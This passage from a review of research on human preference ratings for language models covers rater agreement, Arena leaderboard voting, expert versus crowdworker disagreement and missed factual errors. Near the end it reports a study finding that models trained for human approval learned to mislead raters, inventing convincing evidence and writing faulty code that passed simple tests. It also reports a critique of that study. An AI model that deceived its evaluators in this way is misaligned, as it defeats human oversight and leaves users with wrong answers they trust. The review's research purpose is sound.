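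Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. About a quarter came from mistakes or gaps in knowledge. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Over 40% came from differences of opinion, with 23% due to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave and 21% due to different views of what makes research valuable. Low agreement among these experts, who took their time, was therefore mostly not a sign of carelessness.

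### Why the agreement rates do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line these figures up and conclude that some developers had better raters than others.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Summaries of Reddit posts | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened raters with each other | Answers to varied requests | 73% |
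| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | Replies in open-ended chats | 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals with each other | Professional work | 71% |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers with a confident colleague | Selected research proposals | 77% |

On that reading, contractors comparing Reddit summaries were as reliable as safety researchers and more reliable than professionals who spent an hour on each comparison. But the developers did not all count agreement the same way. Suppose two raters judge ten items. They pick the same answer on six and opposite answers on two, and on the other two, one rater calls a tie while the other picks an answer. Their verdicts match on 60% of the items. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which would make the figure six out of eight, or 75%. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half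 credit when only one grader called a tie, which would make it 70%.

The difficulty of the comparisons affects agreement at least as much as differences between raters do. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement among the researchers themselves ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. That range is slightly larger than the 14-point gap between the agreement rates for their raters and for those of Bai and colleagues. If comparisons get harder as a developer's models improve, its agreement rate can fall even with the same raters.

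Hiring practices affect the figures too. OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, so some of the high agreement it reported came from that selection. Bai and colleagues did not select for agreement, which may partly explain their lower figure. None of the rates in the table is corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha, which do correct for chance, less suitable for results that include ties, although both have versions for ordered scores.

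Developers' records are more useful for identifying particular failures, such as a preference for copied summaries or dead links, and for setting limits on how many votes could have been random. They are much less useful for finding causes, because several conditions usually changed together. Stiennon and colleagues paid their raters by the hour, supervised them closely and gave them a narrow task. Bai and colleagues paid most of their raters by the task, supervised them less closely and had them write their own conversations. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in agreement. To measure the effect of pay alone, a developer would have to assign raters at random to hourly or per-task pay and give both groups the same items, training and instructions.

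## Open voting sites: how many careless votes change a ranking

Developers can train their raters, pay them and stop hiring those who do poor work. An open voting site has far less control because its raters are unpaid visitors it knows very little about. The best-known such site, Arena (formerly LMArena), reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

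### How Arena collects and checks votes

Anyone can vote on Arena as often as they like. To attract visitors, Chiang and colleagues offered free use of the models. This rewards people for asking questions, whether or not they vote carefully. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Some votes now come from people who did not visit the site to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and those votes have counted towards the rankings since May. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena found that those who did vote favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, which removes the average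 effect from the scores. But if someone picked the left-hand answer out of habit, no correction can recover which answer they would have chosen after reading both.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard but sets no standard for how carefully people vote. The site's changelogs describe two filters, neither of which tests whether the voter read the answers. In July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site tightened its limit on how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also discards conversations where a visitor tried to find out which model was answering; these account for less than 4%.

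In September 2025, LMArena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that their choices are arbitrary. It did not publish the test or the number of votes removed. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes and reported that the rankings barely changed.

An earlier test by Chiang and colleagues shows why such people are hard to catch. It compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags anyone whose choices are too unlikely. They tried it on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 abnormal users, who misbehaved only some of the time. A visitor who asks a sensible question and then votes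 without reading would be even harder to detect, especially when the models are closely matched, because attentive visitors also split about evenly.

### Replacing 10% of the votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless visitors by replacing some votes with random ones in a set of about 55,000 public votes on 64 models. They then recalculated the ranking and tracked three of the models.

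| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. These moves were probably due to chance, since random votes spread evenly over all the models shouldn't change the order on average. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose well above its original rank with 10%, which would be odd if random votes consistently moved a model in one direction. The paper gives one rank for each setting and doesn't show how much the ranks vary over repeated draws.

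The ranks were also already uncertain. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, an average of at most about 1,800 each. A score based on 1,800 votes has a 95% margin of error of at least ±16 Elo points. In LMArena's 2025 example, neighbouring models in the top ten were about seven points apart. If the gaps here were similar, each model could already have been two places too high or too low. Replacing 180 of a model's 1,800 votes with coin flips would typically move its score by only about four points, so moves of five places suggest that many models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores. A model with a clear lead and tens of thousands of votes would be much harder to move from its rank.

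Zhao and colleagues treated the original votes as correct, although some of those must have been careless too. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra 10% of random votes. They point out that nobody has studied how visitors to such sites behave, so they could not estimate the real share of careless votes.

The votes put a rough upper limit on the share cast at random. In the early data from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo won 90% of 144 battles against Mistral-7b-instruct, a much weaker model. If more than 20% of those votes had been coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo's expected win rate would have been below 90%, even if it had won all the others. Allowing for the small sample raises the limit to about 30%. The limit doesn't cover visitors who skim the answers, and today's visitors may behave differently.

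Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem from careless voting. In the same simulations, votes cast to promote a model generally moved it further than random votes did.

### Careful raters who disagree

A site could filter out careless visitors by removing the people who disagree most with everyone else, if careful visitors didn't also disagree. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea with four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language research. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They judged four models' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities including reasoning and writing style.

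Zhao and colleagues measured the students' agreement on each quality for four pairs of models, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The 20 results ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06, barely above chance. The students agreed poorly even when comparing GPT-4o with the much older GPT-3.5.

Four students are a small sample, and Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which opinions were likely to differ. On ordinary Arena prompts, the graduate students who fact-checked answers for Chiang and colleagues agreed on 79 to 90% of comparisons. Careless votes are therefore hardest to identify on subjective requests, where a vote against the majority may come from someone who clicked at random or from someone who read both answers and valued different things.

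Zhao and colleagues suggest assessing each rater rather than each vote, because raters who disagree about particular answers often still rank the models similarly. But that takes many votes from each person. If attentive visitors choose the stronger model 64% of the time, then by Lee's rule of thumb it would take about 134 votes to show that one visitor was doing better than chance. The average visitor in the early data cast fewer than three, so this method works only for the most active people.

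Zhao and colleagues also argue against throwing away votes that reflect honest disagreement. If people are evenly divided over two models' answers to everyday questions, the models may be about equally useful for those questions, and the ranking should show that.

### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, about 0.003%, and first place passed from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing three votes was enough to change which model came fifth.

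The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculates the scores. The removed votes are therefore not a random sample. Because the recalculation is exact, every reversal it finds is real, though it may miss others.

Both removed votes recorded surprising defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview, by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence in a Bradley-Terry ranking. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a defeat lowers its score nine times as much as a victory raises it. A careless vote between mismatched models can therefore matter more than one between closely matched models. Huang and colleagues had a language model review the two votes, and it classified both as untypical of what users would prefer. The voters may still have been careful,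 since a strong model sometimes gives a bad answer.

Random carelessness does much less damage to a ranking than a worst-case choice of votes, because random errors go in both directions. Suppose model X beats model Y by 5,150 votes to 4,850. Someone who could choose which votes to delete would need to remove only 301 of X's wins, or 3% of all votes, to put Y ahead. Now suppose instead that 10% of the votes, chosen at random, become coin flips. X's lead of 300 would shrink to about 270, typically give or take 44, and Y would almost never overtake it, even though more than three times as many votes were affected.

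The Chatbot Arena data contained about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes. Two random votes from careless visitors would therefore be very unlikely to change the leader, even if some other pairs would also have done so. The result shows how close the top two models were. Huang and colleagues found similar sensitivity in other rankings.

| Ranking | Removed votes or games that changed first place | Share |
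|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing 17 games was enough to change the top team in a basketball ranking, even though game results contain no careless votes. So a first place that changes when a few results are removed is not evidence of bad raters. MT-bench's ranking was the hardest to change, and Huang and colleagues think its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions probably helped. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a ranking is also harder to change when the gap between the top two is larger.

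Since November 2025, Arena has shown some of this uncertainty as a "rank spread" beside each model's position, which gives the best and worst rank consistent with the confidence intervals. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. This discourages readers from making too much of a tiny lead, but Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also make a model lose its sole first place in a ranking based on confidence intervals.

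### The operators' replies and evidence

The LMArena operators' best-known public reply to critics was about favouritism, not careless voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused the site of favouring large companies, for example by letting Meta test 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. According to the news site The Decoder, the operators answered that the rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences". In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but a larger number of votes does not show that people voted carefully.

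The operators have studied that question more directly. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles, visitors agreed with the students 73 to 83% of the time. They attribute most of the gap between visitors and students to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, visitors agreed with doctoral students on 72% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the students agreed with each other on 77%. On a larger sample, the students' votes ranked the models in much the same order as the visitors' votes (correlation 0.87).

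A random vote would match an expert's about half the time. If attentive visitors would agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other, these figures imply that 19% of votes in the image study were random. The same calculation gives 36% for Chiang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13b, but only 3% for their comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5. The samples are too small for reliable estimates, and visitors who read carefully but missed errors would also agree with experts less often. Chiang and colleagues also chose contests that GPT-4-Turbo won easily, so the results show little about whether visitors can tell two leading models apart.

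Visitors do not seem to have become much less attentive over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher, which suggests many were applying a standard rather than clicking at random.

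More random voting would also have pulled the stronger model's share of decisive votes towards 50%. That share did not change in 2024, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point a month. But if attentive voters chose the stronger model 64% of the time, the share of random votes could have grown by nearly two percentage points a month without a detectable effect. A high but constant level of random voting would not have made the stronger model's share change over time.

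Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human ratings to AI developers, so it has an interest in the result. If there were no ties and every vote had been random, its reviewers would have disagreed with only about half of them. Carelessness alone therefore can't easily explain the figure. Surge AI attributes the disagreement to visitors rewarding answers that look impressive, which would be a shared bias.

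Arena acknowledges that votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims is slow. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and human votes at 75%. Automated search agents check the claims in a sample of answers. Most of the models that visitors like best lose points as accuracy gets more weight, and across all models the accuracy and vote scores are only weakly related. One reason may be that visitors miss errors, but the scores can also differ because an answer that makes no factual claims can't lose on accuracy, even if visitors find it unhelpful.

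Arena has also tried to get more informative votes by selecting harder questions. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of votes from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly even with Grok 4.1 on the general leaderboard, five points behind, but led it by 105 points on the Expert one. On the Elo scale, a 105-point lead means Claude would win about 65% of the time.

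LMArena attributes the difference to expert users' higher standards. But the site selects the prompts and does not check voters' qualifications, so the difference may come from harder questions, better judges or both. Separating these explanations would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same answers.

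## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

MultiPref is one of the few datasets that record how experts and ordinary raters judged the same answers. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two pools on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. Usually one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner, but on 9.2% of the pairs they picked opposite winners. Jha also ranked the six models from each pool's votes, and the two rankings were identical.

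The same thing happened with MT-bench, whose ranking Huang and colleagues had found the hardest to change. Its creators and the experts they recruited gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, but both groups put the six models in the same order. Neither group consisted of crowdworkers, so disagreements of this size can arise without unskilled raters.

### How much disagreement chance would produce

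Jha left out most of MultiPref because the raters within a pool so often disagreed. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, and since two people can't form a majority when they split, the pool's verdict depends on the rule for handling splits. If every split counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. These are the same 265 or so reversals as before, divided by a larger total. If a split between the two answers goes to the first one, and a split between an answer and a tie goes to the answer, the figure rises to 29.8%. In all the extra reversals, at least one pool had not agreed on a winner.

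Jha ranked six models under five rules, and four of the rules gave the same ranking. The fifth changed the positions of four models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, where the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first.

Expertise may explain little of even the 9.2%. Suppose two pairs of raters come from the same pool, there are no ties, and each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better answer. When both pairs are unanimous, they will pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. To measure the effect of the choice of pool, researchers would have to compare experts with other experts as well as with crowdworkers. MultiPref has two experts per item, and this comparison would need at least four.

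The win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the votes were independent and the models appeared equally often, random disagreement would produce shifts of only about one point in a dataset this size. The two pools therefore probably favour slightly different models, though a few raters who each cast many votes could also explain the larger shifts.

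### Why the rankings matched

Two models change places only if the lower one gains more from the change of rater pool than the gap between them. In MultiPref, the difference between two models' shifts in win rate had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Jha used this figure to estimate what would happen on longer leaderboards with models spread evenly over the same 20-point range of win rates.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
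|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

With six models, each of the five neighbouring pairs has about a 6% chance of swapping order. With ten models there are nine pairs, and each has about a 20% chance because the models are closer together. The identical rankings therefore reflect the small number of models and the wide gaps between them more than whether it matters who votes.

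The estimate assumes that the shifts are independent, follow a bell curve, and would be as large for other models as for these six. As a check, Jha drew new random samples of the MultiPref items and recomputed both rankings, finding at least one swap 28% of the time. This almost exactly matches the estimate but gives it only limited support. The real gaps between the six models are uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculated that the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the same formula to all the real gaps gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap. The resampling also kept the original raters, so it tested the effect of new questions more than that of new raters.

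The exact probabilities are therefore rough, and Jha notes that six models are too few to test the calculation properly. But uneven gaps make swaps more likely, so the broader conclusion still holds that long leaderboards depend on the rater pool. Most of these swaps would be between models only a point or two apart, so they matter to a company that advertises first place but much less to someone choosing between the first model and the eighth.

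### LLM judges sided with the crowd

Averaging hides disagreements over single items, but some researchers use the verdicts individually, for example to check LLM judges. Jha tested three LLM judges on MultiPref, two Qwen models and one from Google. All three matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On items where the two groups disagreed, one Qwen model matched the crowdworkers 46% of the time, the experts 34%, and neither 20%. A developer could therefore make a judge look more accurate by comparing it with crowdworkers instead of experts.

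The reason is unclear. Jha first thought that random errors by the judges were hiding part of the effect. If so, the most consistent judge would have leaned furthest towards the crowd, but it leaned least. Jha now suggests that the judges may have picked up crowd preferences in training, because developers often train models on crowdworkers' votes, but has not been able to test this.

Language models do not always resemble crowdworkers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a panel of language models sorted texts using the categories from 14 research papers. The panel agreed more closely with the human coders than crowdworkers did (average alpha 0.33 versus 0.20). This is compatible with the earlier result, because applying written categories is a different task from choosing a favourite answer.

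### Teachers and stories by GPT-2

Earlier studies found wider gaps between experts and crowdworkers, partly because of how they presented the texts. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers score short stories from 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrote another 200 from the same prompts. The table shows how much higher the human stories scored on average.

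| Quality | Workers who saw one kind of story | Workers who saw both side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

The first column gives ranges because different workers scored the human stories on three different days. These workers barely distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, while the teachers distinguished them clearly. But the teachers had a standard of comparison because they had read the human stories a week before GPT-2's, whereas each worker in the first column saw only one kind. When workers saw the two stories together, as they would in a preference test, the lead they gave the human stories grew to about two-thirds of the lead the teachers gave them on every quality except grammar. One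 would expect this result if the workers judged as well as the teachers but a third of their scores were unrelated to the stories.

Many workers hurried. On average, 42% of the scores came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, whereas the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written ones. On one day, removing the fast workers raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. This suggests that the workers judged coherence less well than the teachers mainly because they made less effort, though the comparison covers only one day and only human-written stories.

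For a later paper, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three other teachers read 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories in random order. They still preferred the human stories on every quality except grammar, so reading order can't explain the earlier result.

When rating GPT-2's stories, the teachers agreed much more about whether a story followed its prompt than about whether it was enjoyable. Their alpha was 0.54 for relevance but −0.07 for likability, which is no better than chance.

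### Professional translators

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. Both groups scored ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, most by machines and a few by people. The professionals ranked every set of human translations above every machine set. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine set first and one of the two human sets seventh.

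How much professionals and crowdworkers disagreed depended on the language pair. From English to German, they ordered only 3 of the 45 pairs of translations differently. From Chinese to English, they differed on 17. The crowd gave eight of the ten Chinese-to-English sets average scores between 4.99 and 5.11, so tiny differences decided their order, as with close models on a leaderboard. The crowd's scores were also noisier because only one crowdworker scored each sentence, compared with three professionals.

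A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in the same translations and produced nearly the same ranking as the first group. This is strong evidence of skill, because different people using a different method are unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. Freitag and colleagues also found that these error-based rankings agreed poorly with the official results of the translation competition that supplied the texts. That comparison is weaker evidence about the raters, because the competition also used a different scoring method.

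Crowdworkers may have underrated one of the German translations, which linguists had reworded as freely as they could while keeping the meaning. Both professional groups placed it third, ahead of all the machine translations, while the crowd placed it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes a similar finding, that crowdworkers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content.

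### Experts and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a test in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared fiction passages by people and by AI. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, without extra training on an author's books, the readers with graduate training strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. General readers leaned toward the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

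Random votes cannot cause a reversal like this, so general readers must have tended either to like the AI's style or to miss its faults. They agreed with one another much less than the trained readers did (a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41). The paper attributes this to general readers' varied tastes, but some careless voting would also lower agreement.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers some evidence that differences in taste help explain why lay readers and experts disagree. It sorted readers by the features of the stories they rated highly, and one of the two main groups, mostly lay readers, favoured accessible writing with a varied vocabulary. This suggests that these readers were following a consistent standard of their own, not simply failing to apply the experts' standard.

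When experts and crowdworkers disagree, it can be hard to say which group is right. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups judged replies to people who were describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding. The experts may have noticed dismissiveness that the crowdworkers missed, but if a reply is meant to comfort an ordinary person, an ordinary person's reaction is also evidence of whether it worked.

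### Differences between groups of the public

Two large datasets record differences among ordinary people, although their participants did not judge the same answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries before having them talk to 21 language models. Participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people rated them highly. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across almost the whole scale.

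People broadly agree that a false statement is a fault, so a rater who overlooks one has made a mistake by their own standards. They disagree about whether a model should share their values, so raters may split on a moral question without anyone making a mistake. Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected such splits.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports votes on 28 models from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. The three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In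 Britain it came second among the younger group and tenth among the older one.

The same decline appeared in two countries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But participants chose their own topics, and Magistral may have been better at the topics younger people chose. Both age groups would have to judge the same conversations to separate the effect of taste from the effect of topic.

### Disagreement as error

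Whether raters disagree about a pair of answers seems to depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data in two ways, by choosing the better answer and by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. The pairs that caused sharp disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same pairs.

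Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure somewhat different things, but random mistakes would also scatter the disagreements. A student's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students' verdicts matched when choosing between answers (59%). The difference is larger after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40), so students did have some stable preferences. But much of the disagreement between students did not come from consistent differences in what they wanted.

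The teachers provide more direct evidence of error. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of them to reconsider 60 of their sharpest disagreements. In about 20% of cases, one teacher disagreed with their own earlier score, which had been a lapse of judgement. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked background knowledge. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. A disagreement that disappears once someone points out a missed detail was probably not a difference in taste.

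On this view, developers should collect enough votes for random errors to cancel out and hire experts wherever answers can be checked for mistakes. The translation study supports this because two groups of professionals independently reached almost the same ranking, while the crowd made errors in a consistent direction. If developers treated every disagreement as a legitimate difference of opinion, they could mistake a model whose errors are hard to spot for one with a different style.

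### Disagreement as information

*Diverging Preferences* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the MultiPref paper. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on around 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers attributed more than 75% of the disagreements they sampled at least partly to matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, a similar dataset.

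These percentages probably overstate the role of taste. The researchers examined only the disagreements, but almost any two answers differ in length, including pairs on which all raters agree. They also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, so a careless vote between a long answer and a short one would look to them like a disagreement about length.

A stronger argument is that some disagreements are too emphatic or too systematic to be mistakes. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs, at least one rater considered the first answer significantly better and at least one other rater considered the second significantly better. Indifferent raters would rarely give such strong ratings. General readers and trained writers leaned in opposite directions, and Magistral did worse with older raters in both countries. Errors that are random and equally common in every group would not produce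 these patterns.

With enough raters per item, researchers can also see which questions divide people. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 verdicts on each comparison of answers to open-ended requests, and how evenly people split varied widely between comparisons. Two experts and two crowdworkers are too few to show this, because they can easily split two to two by chance even when most people would prefer the same answer.

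The teachers' discussions are also weaker evidence of error than they appear. Karpinska and colleagues left likability out of the session because it was subjective, so the 80% covers only qualities the teachers were more likely to agree on. One teacher may also have given way out of politeness. When a split does come from taste, using the majority's verdict discards the minority's preferences, which a developer building products for those people needs to know.

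When experts and crowdworkers disagree, the cause may be error on some qualities and taste on others. The evidence for error is strongest on accuracy and on whether an answer does what the user asked, and the evidence for taste is strongest on style and values. A single vote for the better answer combines all of these qualities, so researchers can't tell from the vote alone whether a disagreement comes from error or taste. They could test this by showing raters a fault and letting them vote again. Raters who had overlooked an invented reference should change their votes, while those who just prefer shorter answers should not.

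## Whether raters can find the faults in an answer, and what helps them

In an ordinary preference test, raters have to find the faults in an answer themselves. To measure how often they succeed, researchers need to know where the faults are, so some plant errors in the answers, while others check the answers slowly and compare their findings with the raters'.

### Errors that barely lower the score

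In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Other crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of fault each text contained, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the material in the request lowered it much less.

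When one of two texts belonged to a different request, the raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random, although someone who only skimmed could do the same. It seems more likely that they missed the factual errors than that they noticed them and didn't care, since people in the PRISM survey put factuality among the qualities they valued most. The raters who marked faults probably missed some errors too, so some of the texts they marked as accurate would also have contained errors, which would make the estimated penalty too small.

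Even when raters were asked about accuracy separately, their judgements of it were not fully independent of relevance. They reported more factual errors in texts written for a different request, although being off-topic does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence which faults they report.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, for example correctly, with deliberate factual errors or with bad grammar, and edited the answers where necessary. 377 Mechanical Turk workers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees made 200. The table gives the Elo scores of six of these versions.

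| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Several major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, lowered an answer's Elo rating by 66 points among the crowdworkers, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered it by 121. Among the experts, the errors lowered the rating by 270 points and the shorter length by 133. The drops for errors imply that crowdworkers would choose the correct answer over an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts.

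The crowdworkers must have favoured length for its own sake or mistaken false details for useful ones, because random votes alone couldn't have put long, wrong answers ahead of short, correct ones. The experts' scores are less precise, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

### Confident mistakes

Tone also affects how many errors raters report. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or hesitantly. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error. Overall, the crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers than for hesitant ones.

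The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A model that admits uncertainty could therefore lose votes for mistakes it didn't make. The researchers' markings are not a perfect standard, since the researchers had designed the experiment and could recognise the hesitant tone.

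*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained to win human approval. In the reading test, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

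| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, first version of the training | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, second version | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lower effort does not explain the increase. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that the students tried.

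In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined that study's training code and found that it cut the reading passages very short. They estimate that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. When they repaired one version of the reading test, training raised the model's accuracy to 72%, whereas accuracy had barely changed in the original. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

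The table is therefore good evidence that plausible wrong answers can fool people who are trying hard, but weak evidence about how often normal training produces such answers. The raters also judged one answer at a time, whereas in a preference test the other answer might have alerted them to the error.

### Specialists checking their own subject

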